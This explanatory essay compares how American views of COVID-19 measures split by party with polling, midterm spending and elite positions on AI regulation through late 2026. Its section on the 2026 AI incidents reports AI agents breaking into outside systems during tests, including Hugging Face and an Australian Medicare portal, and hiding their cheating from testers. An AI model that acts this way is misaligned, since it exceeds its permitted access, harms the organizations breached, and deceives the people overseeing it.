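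A second experiment fits Van Boven's description better. Between October 30 and November 15, 2020, around the presidential election, 2,463 of the American participants judged a plan for sharing vaccines with other countries. Democrats' average support was 1.13 when Biden and other Democrats had proposed the plan and −0.15 when Trump and other Republicans had. Republicans' support was 1.36 for a Republican plan and −0.05 for a Democratic one. The cue effect was 2.60, about four times the average in August, and this time it was larger than the effect of the plan's content. The election may have made people more partisan. Participants had also probably thought less about sharing vaccines than about lockdowns, so they had little besides the proposers' names to judge the plan by.

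Americans were not unusually easy to divide. In August, the cue effect in the United States did not differ significantly from the average. The effect was largest in Sweden (1.13) and Italy (1.05). Flores and colleagues do not explain why it was almost zero in the United Kingdom (0.04). If people in most of these countries respond to cues in similar ways, some countries may have divided more than others because their leaders disagreed more.

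The experiment doesn't measure how large the effect of real cues was. Participants read one short text, whereas Americans heard Trump almost daily for months. But real messages compete with replies, personal experience and other news. By August, many participants had also already heard their own politicians' views on lockdowns, which may have left less for the experiment to change. Experiments with vaccine endorsements had similar limits and also found that a politician's name could raise or lower support.

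### Brazil after Bolsonaro dismissed the risk

Brazil offers evidence about a real leader and real behavior. In March 2020 President Jair Bolsonaro publicly dismissed the danger of the virus and challenged scientific advice. Ajzenman, Cavalcanti and Da Mata (2023), in *More than Words*, used location data from about 60 million phones to see whether his supporters then went out more. Ajzenman and Cavalcanti explain the method in a summary of the research. In simplified form, it estimates

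social distancing = β × (Bolsonaro's 2018 vote share, after his statements) + municipality effect + day effect

As in the American phone studies, the added effects remove lasting differences between places and anything that changed everywhere at once. The coefficient β then measures the additional change in places that had supported Bolsonaro.

After Bolsonaro spoke, social distancing fell in places where he had more support, compared with places where he had less, and credit card spending rose immediately. The change was concentrated in localities with more access to media, active Twitter accounts, and a larger share of evangelical Christians, an important group of his voters. We would expect this pattern if his message caused the change, since it had to reach people and they had to trust him.

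Values rarely shift within days, so differences in values can't easily explain a change that began that fast. They could explain why Bolsonaro's supporters accepted the message and others did not. The main remaining doubt is whether something else happening in pro-Bolsonaro areas at the time, such as local businesses pressing to reopen, contributed to the change.

Brazil's politicians were divided from early in the pandemic. *Can the Coronavirus Heal Polarization?* (Quarcoo and Kleinfeld, 2020) reports that Bolsonaro's stance energized his core supporters but alienated most governors, the leaders of Congress and his own health minister, whom he fired in mid-April. Brazil had no presidential election until 2022, so a pandemic can become partisan without a presidential campaign.

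### Two hosts on Fox News

Because people choose their news, simply comparing viewers with nonviewers can't show how Fox News affected its audience. *Opinions as Facts* (Bursztyn, Rao and colleagues, 2022) partly avoids this problem by comparing two Fox News programs, *Hannity* and *Tucker Carlson Tonight*. The two were the most-watched cable news programs in the country and aired one after the other. Both hosts were conservatives who broadly supported Trump, and the programs' 2019 transcripts were unusually similar in a computer analysis.

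Tucker Carlson and Sean Hannity at first covered the virus in opposite ways. Carlson warned about it from late January 2020 and blamed China for hiding the facts. Hannity hardly mentioned it until the end of February, then played it down and accused Democrats of using it against Trump. By mid-March, after Trump declared a national emergency, both treated it as serious.

On April 3 the researchers surveyed 1,045 Republicans aged 55 and over who watched Fox News at least weekly. Hannity's viewers began taking precautions about four days later than other Fox viewers, and Carlson's about three days earlier. But viewers may have picked the host who matched their own level of worry, or misremembered the dates.

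The economists therefore looked for differences in viewing that had nothing to do with the hosts. They predicted how much more people in each area watched Hannity than Carlson from

share of homes watching other channels during *Hannity* × Fox News' local share of viewers at other hours

Where Fox News is popular and many people have the television on when *Hannity* airs, more people will watch the show, whatever they think of the virus. The model controls separately for Fox News's share of viewers and for the share of people watching television at that hour, so it does more than compare places where Fox News is popular with places where it isn't.

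In areas where this raised Hannity's audience by one standard deviation relative to Carlson's, there were an estimated 26% more COVID-19 deaths by March 28 and 33% more by April 11. The direction of the effect is more reliable than its size. A simpler comparison, which adjusted for local characteristics, gave 4% and 9%. Many counties had few or no recorded deaths by late March, so a large percentage increase can mean few additional deaths, and the April 11 estimate was weakly significant. The programs' effect on staying at home was small, at most 0.8 percentage points, and not statistically significant in a second set of phone data. Bursztyn and colleagues think that washing hands and avoiding crowds earlier mattered more than staying at home.

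Conservative values were compatible with taking the virus seriously. Tucker Carlson, a conservative Fox host, presented it as a threat from China, and his viewers apparently took precautions sooner than other Fox viewers.

Another study, *The Persuasive Effect of Fox News*, by Andrey Simonov and colleagues, measured the effect of the whole channel by combining local ratings with daily data from about 8 million phones. As the researchers explain in a 2020 ProMarket article of the same name, cable companies had long ago assigned channel numbers almost at random. People watch channels with low numbers more often, so the number affects how many people watch Fox News but doesn't depend on local politics.

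A 10% increase in Fox News viewing in a zip code reduced the share of people staying at home by 0.76 percentage points. That is a small part of the total change in behavior that spring, though the researchers calculate that Fox News was more persuasive than typical advertising. The results for CNN and MSNBC, which supported lockdowns, were inconclusive. Two other studies that Bursztyn and colleagues cite used channel numbers to study deaths, and only one found a statistically significant effect.

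Viewers in both parties seem to treat opinion programs as sources of fact. In December 2020, Bursztyn and colleagues offered about 1,000 viewers a gift card for correctly guessing a statistic, such as the unemployment rate or the number of COVID-19 cases. Before guessing, viewers could choose one clip to watch. About 75% of Fox News viewers and 60% of MSNBC viewers chose an opinion program over a straight news program. Raising the reward from $10 to $100 made no difference.

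### Canada and Australia

Canada is the main contrast with the United States because its parties agreed at first. Merkley and colleagues examined 292 Twitter accounts of members of parliament and found none that called the danger overblown. Members of all three main parties emphasized distancing and hygiene to about the same degree. To check whether ordinary Canadians also agreed, the researchers compared Google searches for "coronavirus" in 87 municipalities during March 2020. Searches varied with a municipality's income, education and how urban it was, but not with its Conservative vote.

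Their survey in early April found that the most right-wing Canadians did somewhat less "online distancing", such as working from home, than the most left-wing (0.31 versus 0.41 on a 0-to-1 scale). In-person distancing, such as avoiding crowds, did not vary with ideology. Values therefore made a modest difference without any encouragement from party leaders.

The agreement between Canada's parties broke down before the trucker protests of early 2022. During the summer 2021 election campaign, Prime Minister Justin Trudeau, a Liberal, promised to require vaccination for federal employees and for passengers on planes and trains. The Conservative leader, Erin O'Toole, encouraged vaccination but wanted to let people take tests instead. The small People's Party, which opposed vaccine mandates and passports, won about 5% of the vote, up from under 2% in 2019.

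In January 2022 truckers and their supporters drove to Ottawa, at first to protest a vaccination rule for drivers crossing the US border. They blocked the streets around parliament for three weeks. Several Conservative politicians supported them, including Pierre Poilievre, who became the party's leader that September. Prime Minister Justin Trudeau invoked emergency powers to end the blockade.

Canada's party leaders divided mainly over mandates, not over whether the virus was dangerous, and most Canadians had been vaccinated by then. This fits equally well with the theory that the public stays united as long as leaders do and the theory that compulsion divides people, because the parties' disagreement and the mandates began at the same time.

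Australia helps separate these two theories. In March 2020 it formed a national cabinet of federal and state leaders from different parties, the first such body since 1945, according to Quarcoo and Kleinfeld. Leaders from both major parties then imposed strict lockdowns and vaccine mandates. People protested angrily, and governments within Australia argued at length, notably over Western Australia's closed border, which did not fully reopen until March 2022. But in August 2021 the national cabinet agreed on vaccination targets for ending lockdowns, and neither major party campaigned against vaccination. By early 2022, more than 90% of people aged 16 and over were fully vaccinated. Compulsory measures evidently don't have to divide the main parties if leaders of both impose them. However, Australia had very few COVID-19 deaths in the first two years, which made its policies easier to defend.

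### Other explanations

Conservatives' trust in science fell steadily from 1974 to 2010, while trust among liberals and moderates hardly changed, according to research by the sociologist Gordon Gauchat cited in *COVID-19 Echo Chambers*. So Republicans were more likely to doubt health officials regardless of what Trump said.

Ruisch, Moore and colleagues (2021), in *Examining the Left‐Right Divide Through the Lens of a Global Crisis*, compared more than 30 possible reasons why conservatives worried less about the virus, using online surveys of 4,441 people in April to June 2020. For each one they estimated

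indirect effect = (link between conservatism and the factor) × (link between the factor and concern about the virus, at a given level of conservatism)

A factor can help explain why conservatives were less concerned about the virus only if it is linked to both ideology and concern. Trust in scientists (−0.18) and trust in Trump (−0.14) had the largest indirect effects. A minus sign means that the factor helps to explain conservatives' lower concern. The slant of people's news sources (−0.04) and their knowledge about the virus (−0.03) had much smaller effects. Levin and colleagues found ideological differences even among critical care physicians, which also suggests that knowledge was not the main reason for the difference.

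These are correlations among volunteers, and people may have come to trust Trump more because they already agreed with him about the virus. Some of the psychological differences, taken alone, should also have made conservatives more cautious than liberals. For example, conservatives were more easily disgusted, and people who were easily disgusted worried more about the virus.

**Local exposure.** The first large outbreaks were mostly in Democratic cities, so Democrats had more reason to worry in March 2020. But the partisan gaps remained when researchers compared people or counties with similar case counts, including in the studies that used phone data to track movement. Ruisch and colleagues estimate an indirect effect of only −0.005 for local infections. Olson (2023) found in *Political Polarization and the Coronavirus Pandemic in the United States* that even direct experience of the virus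 had little effect on how serious people thought it was.

Exposure may have had more influence on politicians. Heseltine's *Polarizing Online Elite Rhetoric at the Federal, State, and Local Level* analyzed over four million social media posts by American officials from January 2020 to September 2022. Officials posted more about COVID-19, and in less polarizing language, when local case counts were relatively high.

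The 2020 presidential campaign gave both parties a reason to turn the pandemic into a judgment on Trump. It may also explain why Democrats' willingness to be vaccinated fell briefly in September 2020. Heseltine found that officials' language became less polarizing at the start of the pandemic and more polarizing as it went on, especially among Republicans. But the partisan gaps in mask wearing and vaccination were wide long after the election, so the campaign can explain only part of the division.

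Health officials' mistakes gave people good reasons to distrust them, but they came too late to have started the split. Pew had already found a 26-point partisan gap in perceived danger in mid-March 2020, before the CDC changed its advice on masks and long before officials overstated what vaccines could do. The mistakes probably deepened Republicans' distrust and made it harder to reverse.

### What the systematic review adds

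Ipekci and colleagues reviewed nine studies on whether more polarized people or places behaved differently during the pandemic, which is a separate question from what polarized them. All nine used data from a single point in time and came from the United States or Europe, and most had a high or unclear risk of bias in who took part.

Four of the nine studies linked wider political differences to lower vaccination or less intention to get vaccinated. The results for affective polarization, or dislike of the other side, were mixed. In one American study, people whose state had a governor from the other party reported taking slightly more precautions if they strongly disliked that party. In another, Republicans who disliked Democrats more were less worried about the virus and less supportive of restrictions, but they behaved no differently. Hostility may therefore affect people's stated attitudes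 more than their behavior.

The review's mixed results are a reason for caution about claims that dislike between the parties, by itself, made people ignore health advice. They are not evidence against the studies of Brazil and Fox News, because none of those is among the nine studies in the review.

### How much of the split cues can explain

Messages from leaders and television hosts very likely changed some people's views and behavior. The evidence includes random assignment in seven countries, a sudden change in Brazil, and two natural experiments on American television. These sources have different weaknesses. The messages were probably the largest cause of the American split in spring 2020, but this is much less certain. The measured effects are small compared with partisan gaps of 20 or 30 points, and nobody has established the combined effect of months of repeated messages.

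Existing distrust of scientists probably ranks second, because it affected which messages Republicans were ready to believe. Compulsion and officials' mistakes come next. They made particular disputes more bitter, but the parties were already divided without them. The election year probably mattered less, because the gaps outlasted it. Local exposure seems to have mattered least. This ranking is a judgment, since no study has compared all these causes directly.

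The case that cues caused the split is strongest for hydroxychloroquine, which few people had heard of before conservative media and Trump praised it. It is weakest for vaccination, because Republicans were reluctant to get a vaccine even while Trump was promising one.

Zaller's objection that politicians often say what they expect their voters to want also applies here. Trump may have called for reopening partly because he saw that some of his supporters were impatient. If so, his message could still have done harm by persuading the rest, but another Republican might have said the same thing if Trump had stayed silent.

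## How partisan AI had become by late 2026

In 2026 most supporters of both parties thought the government had done too little to regulate AI. In Congress, most Republicans favored the industry and most Democrats criticized it. So if an AI crisis had begun then, voters would have been less divided than their leaders, much as they were at the start of the pandemic.

People can divide by party over whether they support rules for AI, how much they worry about it, what they think of the companies that build it, and which party they trust to handle it.

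The figures below come from independent pollsters. *Republicans, Democrats now equally concerned about AI in daily life* (Anderson and Bishop, 2025) reports Pew's surveys, and *Voters see AI regulation as urgent, rank safeguards ahead of innovation* (Balara, 2026) reports a Fox News poll run jointly by a Democratic and a Republican firm. The rest are from YouGov's *Many Americans expect big benefits from AI but concerns are rising quickly* (2026) and the Annenberg Public Policy Center's *Many Americans Pessimistic about AI’s Impact* (2026). A negative gap means that more Republicans than Democrats gave the answer.

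| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, 2023 | 46% | 59% | −13 points |
| More concerned than excited about AI in daily life | Pew, June 2025 | 51% | 50% | 1 point |
| The risks of AI are very serious | YouGov, September 2026 | 53% | 29% | 24 points |
| The government has done too little to regulate AI | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 77% | 53% | 24 points |
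| Rules should put the public interest before innovation | Fox News, May 2026 | 83% | 77% | 6 points |
| Trust the US to regulate AI effectively | Pew, March 2025 | 36% | 54% | −18 points |
| Harris would have handled AI regulation better than Trump | Annenberg, February–March 2026 | 73% | 8% | 65 points |

### Worry about AI

Republicans used to be more worried about AI than Democrats. By June 2025, when Pew surveyed 5,023 adults, Republicans' concern had fallen by 9 points in two years and Democrats' had risen by 5, which closed the gap. Democrats' concern had been growing since 2021, when it was 31%. Three-quarters of the increase since then came while Biden was president, so that part can't have been a reaction to Trump's return.

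YouGov's poll of September 18–21, 2026, suggests that Democrats have since become the more worried party. They were 24 points more likely than Republicans to call AI's risks "very serious." The difference in question wording exaggerates the change, because Pew had asked people to weigh concern against excitement. Most people in both parties took the risks seriously, according to *Democrats see AI hate as winning issue heading into 2028* (Mills and Curi, 2026). Still, the gap is close to the 26 points that separated the parties in March 2020 on whether the virus was a major threat. The parties may no longer enter an AI crisis with similar views of how dangerous AI is.

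Worry about AI was common overall. In August 2026, about half of Americans were still more concerned than excited about AI (Park, *Young adults in the U.S. are increasingly wary of AI*, 2026), and in October 64% said it was developing too fast (AP, *Most Americans think artificial intelligence is developing too fast*, 2026). The parties differed partly over jobs. Among employed people in the Annenberg survey, 50% of Democrats and 32% of Republicans worried about losing work to AI.

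### Support for rules

The Annenberg and Fox News polls both found that majorities of each party favored regulation, but the gap between the parties was very different in the two polls. Annenberg asked 1,330 adults to judge the government's record, and some Republicans may have been reluctant to criticize a government that Trump leads. Fox News asked 1,002 registered voters to choose between two goals and did not mention the administration. If about 400 of those voters belonged to each party, the 6-point gap between the parties is barely larger than its margin of error.

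Specific rules also had broad support. In August 2025, majorities of both parties backed five proposals then before Congress, even though many of the same people found the argument about innovation persuasive (University of Maryland's *Majorities of Republicans and Democrats Overwhelmingly Favor the Government Regulating Artificial Intelligence* (2025)).

Voters divided more over how to deal with other countries. In the Fox poll, six in ten Democrats wanted the United States to coordinate AI rules with other nations, and six in ten Republicans wanted it to act alone. *China Fears Drive Polarization On AI Regulations* (Goddard 2026) quotes a Politico poll from September 2026 in which 63% of Americans saw a real possibility that AI could destroy humanity. But Americans were split on whether to slow down if that meant falling behind, and Trump's voters gave more weight to staying ahead of countries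 such as China. A rule that both parties like could lose Republican support once opponents describe it as a gift to China.

Academic studies differ on how deep these divisions go. In December 2025, Lundgren and Tallberg asked 14,239 people in seven countries to choose between pairs of hypothetical regulatory plans (*Governing Artificial Intelligence*, 2026). People chose plans that put safety first 12 percentage points more often than plans that put innovation first. Those who thought AI was risky preferred safety more strongly, but left-right ideology made no difference. The results pool all seven countries, so a weak link with ideology elsewhere could hide a stronger one in the United States.

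Sophie Borwein and colleagues surveyed about 6,000 Americans and Canadians and found that beliefs about AI's economic effects did line up with party (Dolan, 2026, *New research warns of a looming partisan battle over artificial intelligence*). People who saw AI as a threat wanted to restrict it, while optimists preferred to help workers adapt. Both results could be right, since people can agree that AI needs rules and still disagree about who will lose their jobs and what the government owes them.

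### AI companies and trust in the parties

Republicans' and Democrats' opinions of AI companies have diverged quickly. In the Axios Harris Poll 100, a yearly ranking of the reputations of well-known companies, OpenAI scored 1 point higher among Republicans than among Democrats in 2024 and 12 points higher in 2026, Axios reported. The gaps for Nvidia, Meta and X also widened. These are differences in reputation scores, not in the percentage of people who hold a view, so they can't be compared with the gaps in the table. Axios gave no sample size, so a difference of a point or two is hard to interpret.

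Anthropic is an exception, with a gap of only 1 point. Early in 2026 the company refused to let the government use its models for mass domestic surveillance or autonomous weapons. Trump and his defense secretary, Pete Hegseth, then ordered agencies to stop using its products (The Washington Times, 2026). The dispute may have kept Anthropic from sharing the industry's new popularity among Republicans or its unpopularity among Democrats. People seem to judge the companies partly by how they get along with Trump.

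The widest partisan gap on AI is over which party to trust with it. But the 65-point gap over whether Kamala Harris would have regulated AI better than Trump was the smallest among the eight issues that Annenberg tested. The gaps on immigration, inflation and the economy were 75 or 76 points. About 22% of each party's supporters thought Harris and Trump would have done about the same on AI, compared with 6% or 7% on immigration. Naming two presidential candidates in a question encourages people to state their loyalty, so even an issue nobody had thought about would probably produce a large gap.

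Pew found a similar pattern when it asked about institutions. Republicans were more likely than Democrats to trust the United States to regulate AI (54% to 36%), and Democrats were more likely to trust the European Union (54% to about a third). Like ratings of the CDC, these answers depend on who is in charge and could reverse under a Democratic president.

### What party leaders wanted

The parties in Congress were still cooperating on AI in 2024, when House leaders appointed 12 Republicans and 12 Democrats to a task force and all 24 endorsed its 85 recommendations. NOTUS's *I tried to document how every member of Congress feels about AI* describes how that cooperation faded. The reporter, Anusha Mathur, sorted 256 members by their bills and public statements. Nearly 70% of the Republicans were generally positive about AI, and nearly 60% of the Democrats were generally critical. Under 15%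 of each party held the other party's majority view.

Mathur acknowledges that her sorting was subjective. After she asked members to check her work, about a dozen Democrats moved from "critical" to "mixed" because their staff did not want them to look hostile to AI. Only one Republican office asked for a change, to make clear that its member was very positive.

State legislatures went through a similar change. Jacobson, Schiff and Schiff (2026), in *How New Issues Become Polarized*, studied laws passed in Idaho, Colorado and Illinois between 2019 and 2022 and surveyed 129 legislators, about 2% of those they contacted. They found that early bills won support from both parties because neither had a settled position on AI and sponsors relied on academics whom both sides trusted. They list four things that can end such cooperation:

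- The parties define the problem differently, for example as discrimination or as competition with China.
- A bill uses a tool that one party dislikes, such as a new regulator.
- Groups allied with one party become its main advocates.
- Legislators attach AI to a subject that already divides them, such as criminal justice.

The Senate's most famous vote on AI, like its 96-0 vote on pandemic relief, followed a fight over the bill's contents and makes Congress look more united than it was. House Republicans had put a ten-year moratorium on state AI laws into Trump's 2025 tax bill. *Poll finds bipartisan agreement on a key issue*, by Eichen, Theodoridis and colleagues, reports that seventeen Republican governors objected. On July 1, 2025, the Senate voted 99-1 to remove the moratorium. Ted Cruz, who had championed it, voted for removal once it was clearly going to lose.

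After Republican leaders in Congress failed a second time to pass a ban on state AI laws, Trump pursued the same goal by executive order. In December 2025, he told his advisers to draft a "minimally burdensome" national policy. Schneier on Security's *AI Is Going to Emerge as a Key Issue Concerning Voters* argues that this order set the party lines for the midterms, although most voters wanted more regulation. Trump later ordered some additional oversight of AI companies. But in September 2026, when the heads of several AI companies were calling for a slower pace, he blamed the warnings on "negative forces" and said, "Whoever wins AI wins."

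Some Republicans disagree with him openly. Governor Ron DeSantis of Florida has defended the right of states to regulate AI. *Washington's AI paralysis* (Basu, 2026) lists others. Senator Josh Hawley of Missouri was investigating AI's "existential risk," and John Thune, the Senate's Republican leader, was working with the Democrat Amy Klobuchar on a bill to make companies test for and report catastrophic risks. Mike Rogers, a Trump ally running for the Senate in Michigan, said that "we must slow down development."

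Democrats agree that AI is urgent but disagree on what to do about it. Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent who votes with them, and Representative Greg Casar want to ban superintelligent AI and pause advanced development, with prison terms of up to 20 years for violations. Others prefer a bipartisan committee or federal safety reviews. Mills and Curi report that posts about technology by 21 potential presidential candidates nearly quadrupled between January and mid-October 2026. Reset Tech, which campaigns for regulation, commissioned their analysis, which also counted posts on topics other than AI, such as phone bans in schools.

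### The November 2026 midterms

Democrats won control of Congress on November 3, and anger over AI data centers helped them in some races, according to *How AI Backlash Shaped the 2026 Midterms* (Chow, 2026). AI groups on both sides had spent heavily through super PACs, which are allowed to raise unlimited money but not to coordinate with candidates.

Groups that favor light regulation had spent $27.9 million by November 6, and groups that favor safety rules or attack the industry's influence had spent $44.4 million, for a total of $72.3 million, according to Gage (2026), *The AI factions*. Gage runs a Democratic-leaning organization, but the spending figures come from federal filings. A widely quoted figure of $250 million also includes spending by cryptocurrency companies, which was about $170 million according to White (2026), *How crypto and AI lost the midterms*.

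Both sides took money from AI companies or the people who run them. The largest pro-industry network, Leading the Future, received $25 million from OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife Anna, and $25 million each from the investors Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz. Anthropic gave $40 million to Public First Action, whose network backs candidates of both parties who support safety rules.

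Leading the Future lost all three competitive general-election races it entered, including a Senate race in South Carolina. Public First called the results "a crushing blow to the AI industry’s anti-regulatory efforts" (Stan 2026, *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina*). However, most of the Republicans Public First backed also lost, while the Democrats it backed won. In one Florida district, a Democrat backed by Leading the Future beat a Republican backed by Public First. Democrats gained more than 40 House seats, and a candidate's party seems to have mattered much more than which AI group paid for the ads.

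Between them, crypto and AI groups backed the losing side in nine of the 12 competitive races called by the morning after the election (White (2026), *Crypto and AI’s $250 million election goes sideways*). Their most expensive loss was Ohio's Senate race, but that money came from crypto, so the result is weak evidence about AI.

Local ballot measures are better evidence that opposition crosses party lines. Voters opposed data centers in 40 of 41 measures across ten states. Nearly 20 of the measures were in Ohio, which Trump won three times. But the disputes were often about electricity bills and land, and someone who opposes a nearby data center may have no view on the risks of frontier AI. An NBC exit poll that Gage cites also doesn't separate views on AI from views on data centers. It found that 56% of voters called "AI and data centers" a crucial or major factor in their vote, but people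 often agree that a topic mattered when a pollster brings it up.

### Experiments on party and AI policy

The most useful experiment would randomly attribute the same AI policy to Trump, to leading Democrats or to nobody, as Flores and colleagues did with pandemic plans. No published study appears to have done this, though several come close.

Toscano and Stone (2026), in *The Artificial Politics of Artificial Intelligence*, surveyed almost 6,200 voters for the Institute for Family Studies, a conservative group that opposes blocking state AI laws. Each person read about a Democratic or Republican candidate with one position on AI, both chosen at random. For each combination the researchers calculated

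net effect = share more likely to vote for the candidate − share less likely

Trump's voters favored Republican candidates who would make AI companies liable for harm to children. Republicans nationally were roughly neutral about candidates who would limit state AI laws, and Republicans in the states the survey covered in depth, such as Louisiana and Michigan, viewed them negatively. This shows that Republican candidates can support regulating AI without losing votes, but not whether Republican voters would change their minds about a rule if Trump attacked it. People are also poor judges of what would change their vote.

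*Why Artificial Intelligence is not a Salient Issue* (Battiston, Boffa and colleagues, 2026) tested political messages about AI without party labels on 11,418 people in the United States, Germany and Italy in late 2024. A pessimistic statement by an invented politician raised the share of people who wanted government action by 6.7 percentage points, and an optimistic one lowered it by 2.6. Each statement had more effect on people who started with the opposite view of AI, so the messages brought opinions closer together. This fits Zaller's account, since people had no party labels to help them decide which messages to reject.

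Weaker evidence suggests that Democrats might be more opposed to an AI policy when they learn that Trump backs it. In a late 2025 poll for the advocacy group Demand Progress (2025), 57% of Democrats opposed a bill to block state AI laws. When told in a later question that Trump and some Republicans were behind it, 70% wanted Democratic leaders to oppose it. But the two questions measured different things, and the pollster didn't randomly assign them. Experiments may also overstate how much party cues change opinions. *The Effect of Real-news Party Cues* (Skytte, 2025) found that party positions in real news stories, which usually contain more detail about the policy, barely changed people's views.

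### Whether opinion was following leaders

Voters seem to have moved first on regulation. Trump's voters opposed the moratorium on state AI laws by 44% to 23% in June 2025, before the Senate rejected it, according to the Institute for Family Studies' *Americans Oppose the AI Regulation Moratorium by a 3-to-1 Margin* (2025). A third were unsure, and the institute had an interest in the result, but the independent polls of 2026 are consistent with it. After more than a year of Trump's support for the industry, a small majority of Republicans still thought the government had done too little, and dissenters such as DeSantis and Rogers could see those polls. Dean Ball, who helped write Trump's AI plan, told Politico in May 2026 that Republican voters "are not buying this idea that no regulation is the optimal outcome."

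Views of the companies look more like a response to leaders. The partisan gap in views of OpenAI opened in the two years when Trump returned to office and embraced the industry, and no change in OpenAI's products explains why only one party would warm to it. The evidence on worry could support either account. Republicans' concern fell between 2023 and 2025, but Pew's published figures don't show whether the decline began before Trump took office. YouGov's September poll came days after he dismissed the warnings about AI. His remarks might have lowered the worry Republicans reported, but Democrats were also hearing much more about AI from their own leaders.

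So far AI resembles the COVID-19 vaccines more than hydroxychloroquine, because many of Trump's supporters already had doubts about AI and his promotion of it has not removed them. But many Americans who are uneasy about AI in general have never heard of particular measures, such as licenses for frontier AI or limits on computing power. As with hydroxychloroquine, most people have little basis for judging these measures except who supports and who opposes them.

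## Would a sudden AI crisis split the parties as fast?

An AI crisis could split the parties over the government's response within weeks, as COVID-19 did, if Trump and Democratic leaders took opposite sides. But Republican politicians openly disagree about AI, and Republican voters approve of Trump's handling of AI much less than they once approved of his handling of the virus. A split is therefore less certain than the comparison with COVID-19 suggests, and might come more slowly.

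### The argument from COVID-19

People who expect a split usually reason like this:

1. Americans' views of COVID-19 measures split by party within months.
2. The causes were general ones, such as leader cues and distrust of experts, and had little to do with the virus itself.
3. The same causes would be present in an AI crisis.
4. So views of the response to an AI crisis would also split by party, about as fast.

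An essay on LessWrong, a forum where many people discuss AI risk, makes the comparison most directly, likening AI safety now to pandemic safety just before COVID-19. It argues, mainly on economic grounds, that AI fits the existing division between the parties because it threatens the jobs of professionals, who lean left, while benefiting business owners and, at first, manual workers. This argument concerns job losses over years, so it applies less well to a shock that arrives in a day.

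*Preventing AI safety politicization*, a post on a similar forum, is more relevant to a sudden crisis. It uses a theory by the political scientists Frank Baumgartner and Bryan Jones. Most of the time, a small circle of agencies, committees and interest groups handles an issue and changes policy slowly. A disaster or scandal can push the issue into open conflict between the parties, and policy then changes abruptly. The post also lists issues that mostly avoided partisan conflict, such as protecting the ozone layer, where the evidence of a problem was clear and the industry helped design the solution. In an AI crisis, the evidence might be unclear and the industry might not help.

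*AI scares and changing public beliefs* cites climate change as a warning, pointing out that much of the public became more skeptical as the evidence grew stronger.

Critics of lockdowns make the comparison for the opposite purpose. The Brownstone Institute's *How a Techno-Optimist Became a Grave Skeptic* argues that officials who claim extraordinary powers in the name of safety rarely give them up, and that the overconfidence of the pandemic years has returned in discussions of AI oversight. Opponents of an AI emergency order would already have arguments, organizations and a grievance from the pandemic, whereas opponents of closures in March 2020 had to work out their case as they went along.

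*The current AI strategic landscape* suggests that a large enough event could break up the existing political alliances rather than split people along party lines. Lakshya Jain, data director of the political magazine The Argument, compared AI with abortion in a discussion the magazine published. Polls taken before the Supreme Court overturned *Roe v. Wade* did not show how much the decision would hurt Republicans. Current polls on AI may be just as poor a guide to what voters would do after a disaster.

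### Whether the premises hold

The parties did divide over COVID-19 measures within months, but they already disagreed about the danger of the virus in mid-March 2020.

The causes were also general, but leaders' cues divide people only when the leaders disagree, and in Australia the main parties' leaders mostly agreed. The COVID-19 record therefore supports the prediction that an AI crisis will split the parties if their leaders take opposite sides.

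The same causes may not be as strong in an AI crisis. In March 2020, 83% of Republicans called Trump's response to the virus good or excellent. *Trump and AI* (2026), a poll of 1,007 likely voters on September 15–16, found that only 40% of Republicans approved of his handling of AI policy and 42% were unsure, although 77% approved of his performance as president. Trump might therefore have less influence over Republicans on AI than he had on the virus. But people who are unsure may be the quickest to take a cue in an emergency, and the virus poll came after the crisis had begun.

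### Reactions to the AI incidents of 2026

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that its AI agents had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, during a cybersecurity test. *Senate Hearing Weighs Threats From Unrestrained AI Agents After OpenAI Hack* (Liu, 2026) reports testimony that about 700 agents took part and spent days trying to hide their cheating on the test. On July 30 Anthropic disclosed that its Claude model had entered the systems of three outside organizations during testing, according to CBS News' *Anthropic reveals Claude "gained unauthorized access" to "real-world systems" during testing* (2026).

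The first political reactions looked partisan. *OpenAI, Anthropic questioned over AI agents escaping tests*, a Reuters story in The Jerusalem Post, describes letters that House Democrats sent to the two companies on August 10. Twenty-nine signed the letter to OpenAI, and 22 signed the one to Anthropic. Trump's administration had said very little about the break-ins. Three days before the letters, Trump had complained that lawmakers wanted to regulate the industry "out of business."

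By September members of both parties were demanding answers. Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, wrote to OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, on September 9 (Blumenthal, *Blumenthal Demands Answers from Sam Altman After New Reporting*, 2026). The next day Josh Hawley, a Republican, opened an investigation, and Chris Van Hollen, a Democrat, asked OpenAI to give federal cybersecurity agencies access to information about its models (ABC News, *Senators from both parties question OpenAI on breach of AI startup*, 2026). Hawley then chaired the September 30 hearing and called for developers to pay for damage their systems cause. *Senators Press for Liability and Transparency After 'Rogue AI' Incident* (Krishnan, 2026) describes this as a product-liability standard, like the one for makers of faulty goods.

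On September 24, Prime Minister Anthony Albanese revealed that an OpenAI agent had broken into an Australian government portal for Medicare statistics in June. The agent opened public and non-public files (Coker, 2026, *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal*), but Albanese said it was not believed to have reached personal information (SBS News, 2026, *OpenAI agent hacked Medicare, Albanese reveals*). He raised the breach in a speech at the United Nations and complained to Altman about OpenAI's slow disclosure (Hollingworth, 2026, *Breached! PM calls OpenAI hack of Medicare “unacceptable”*). *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, 2026) later published emails and texts that showed delays in the government's own handling of the breach.

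Several polls help show whether American voters' reactions to the incidents differed by party. They include the University of Wisconsin–Madison's *AI Topline 1* (2026), a July YouGov survey, and an AP-NORC poll described in *Most adults think AI is developing too fast* (Labow, 2026).

| View | Poll | Democrats | Republicans | Partisan gap |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI is at least somewhat risky for society | University of Wisconsin–Madison, published July 2026 | 85% | 84% | 1 point |
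| AI is advancing too quickly | YouGov, July 25–27 | 68% | 56% | 12 points |
| Safety matters more than innovation | *Trump and AI*, September 15–16 | 80% | 73% | 7 points |
| AI is developing too quickly | AP-NORC (Labow), September 24–28 | 76% | 54% | 22 points |

The partisan gap in worry about the speed of AI was 10 points wider in late September than in late July, mostly because more Democrats were worried. But different pollsters asked the two questions, and each party's figures have sampling error, so the real change could be much smaller. YouGov's *Liberals are increasingly likely to worry about AI ending humanity* reports that worry about this outcome rose from 42% to 61% among liberals between 2023 and September 2026, but hardly changed among conservatives (45% and 44%).

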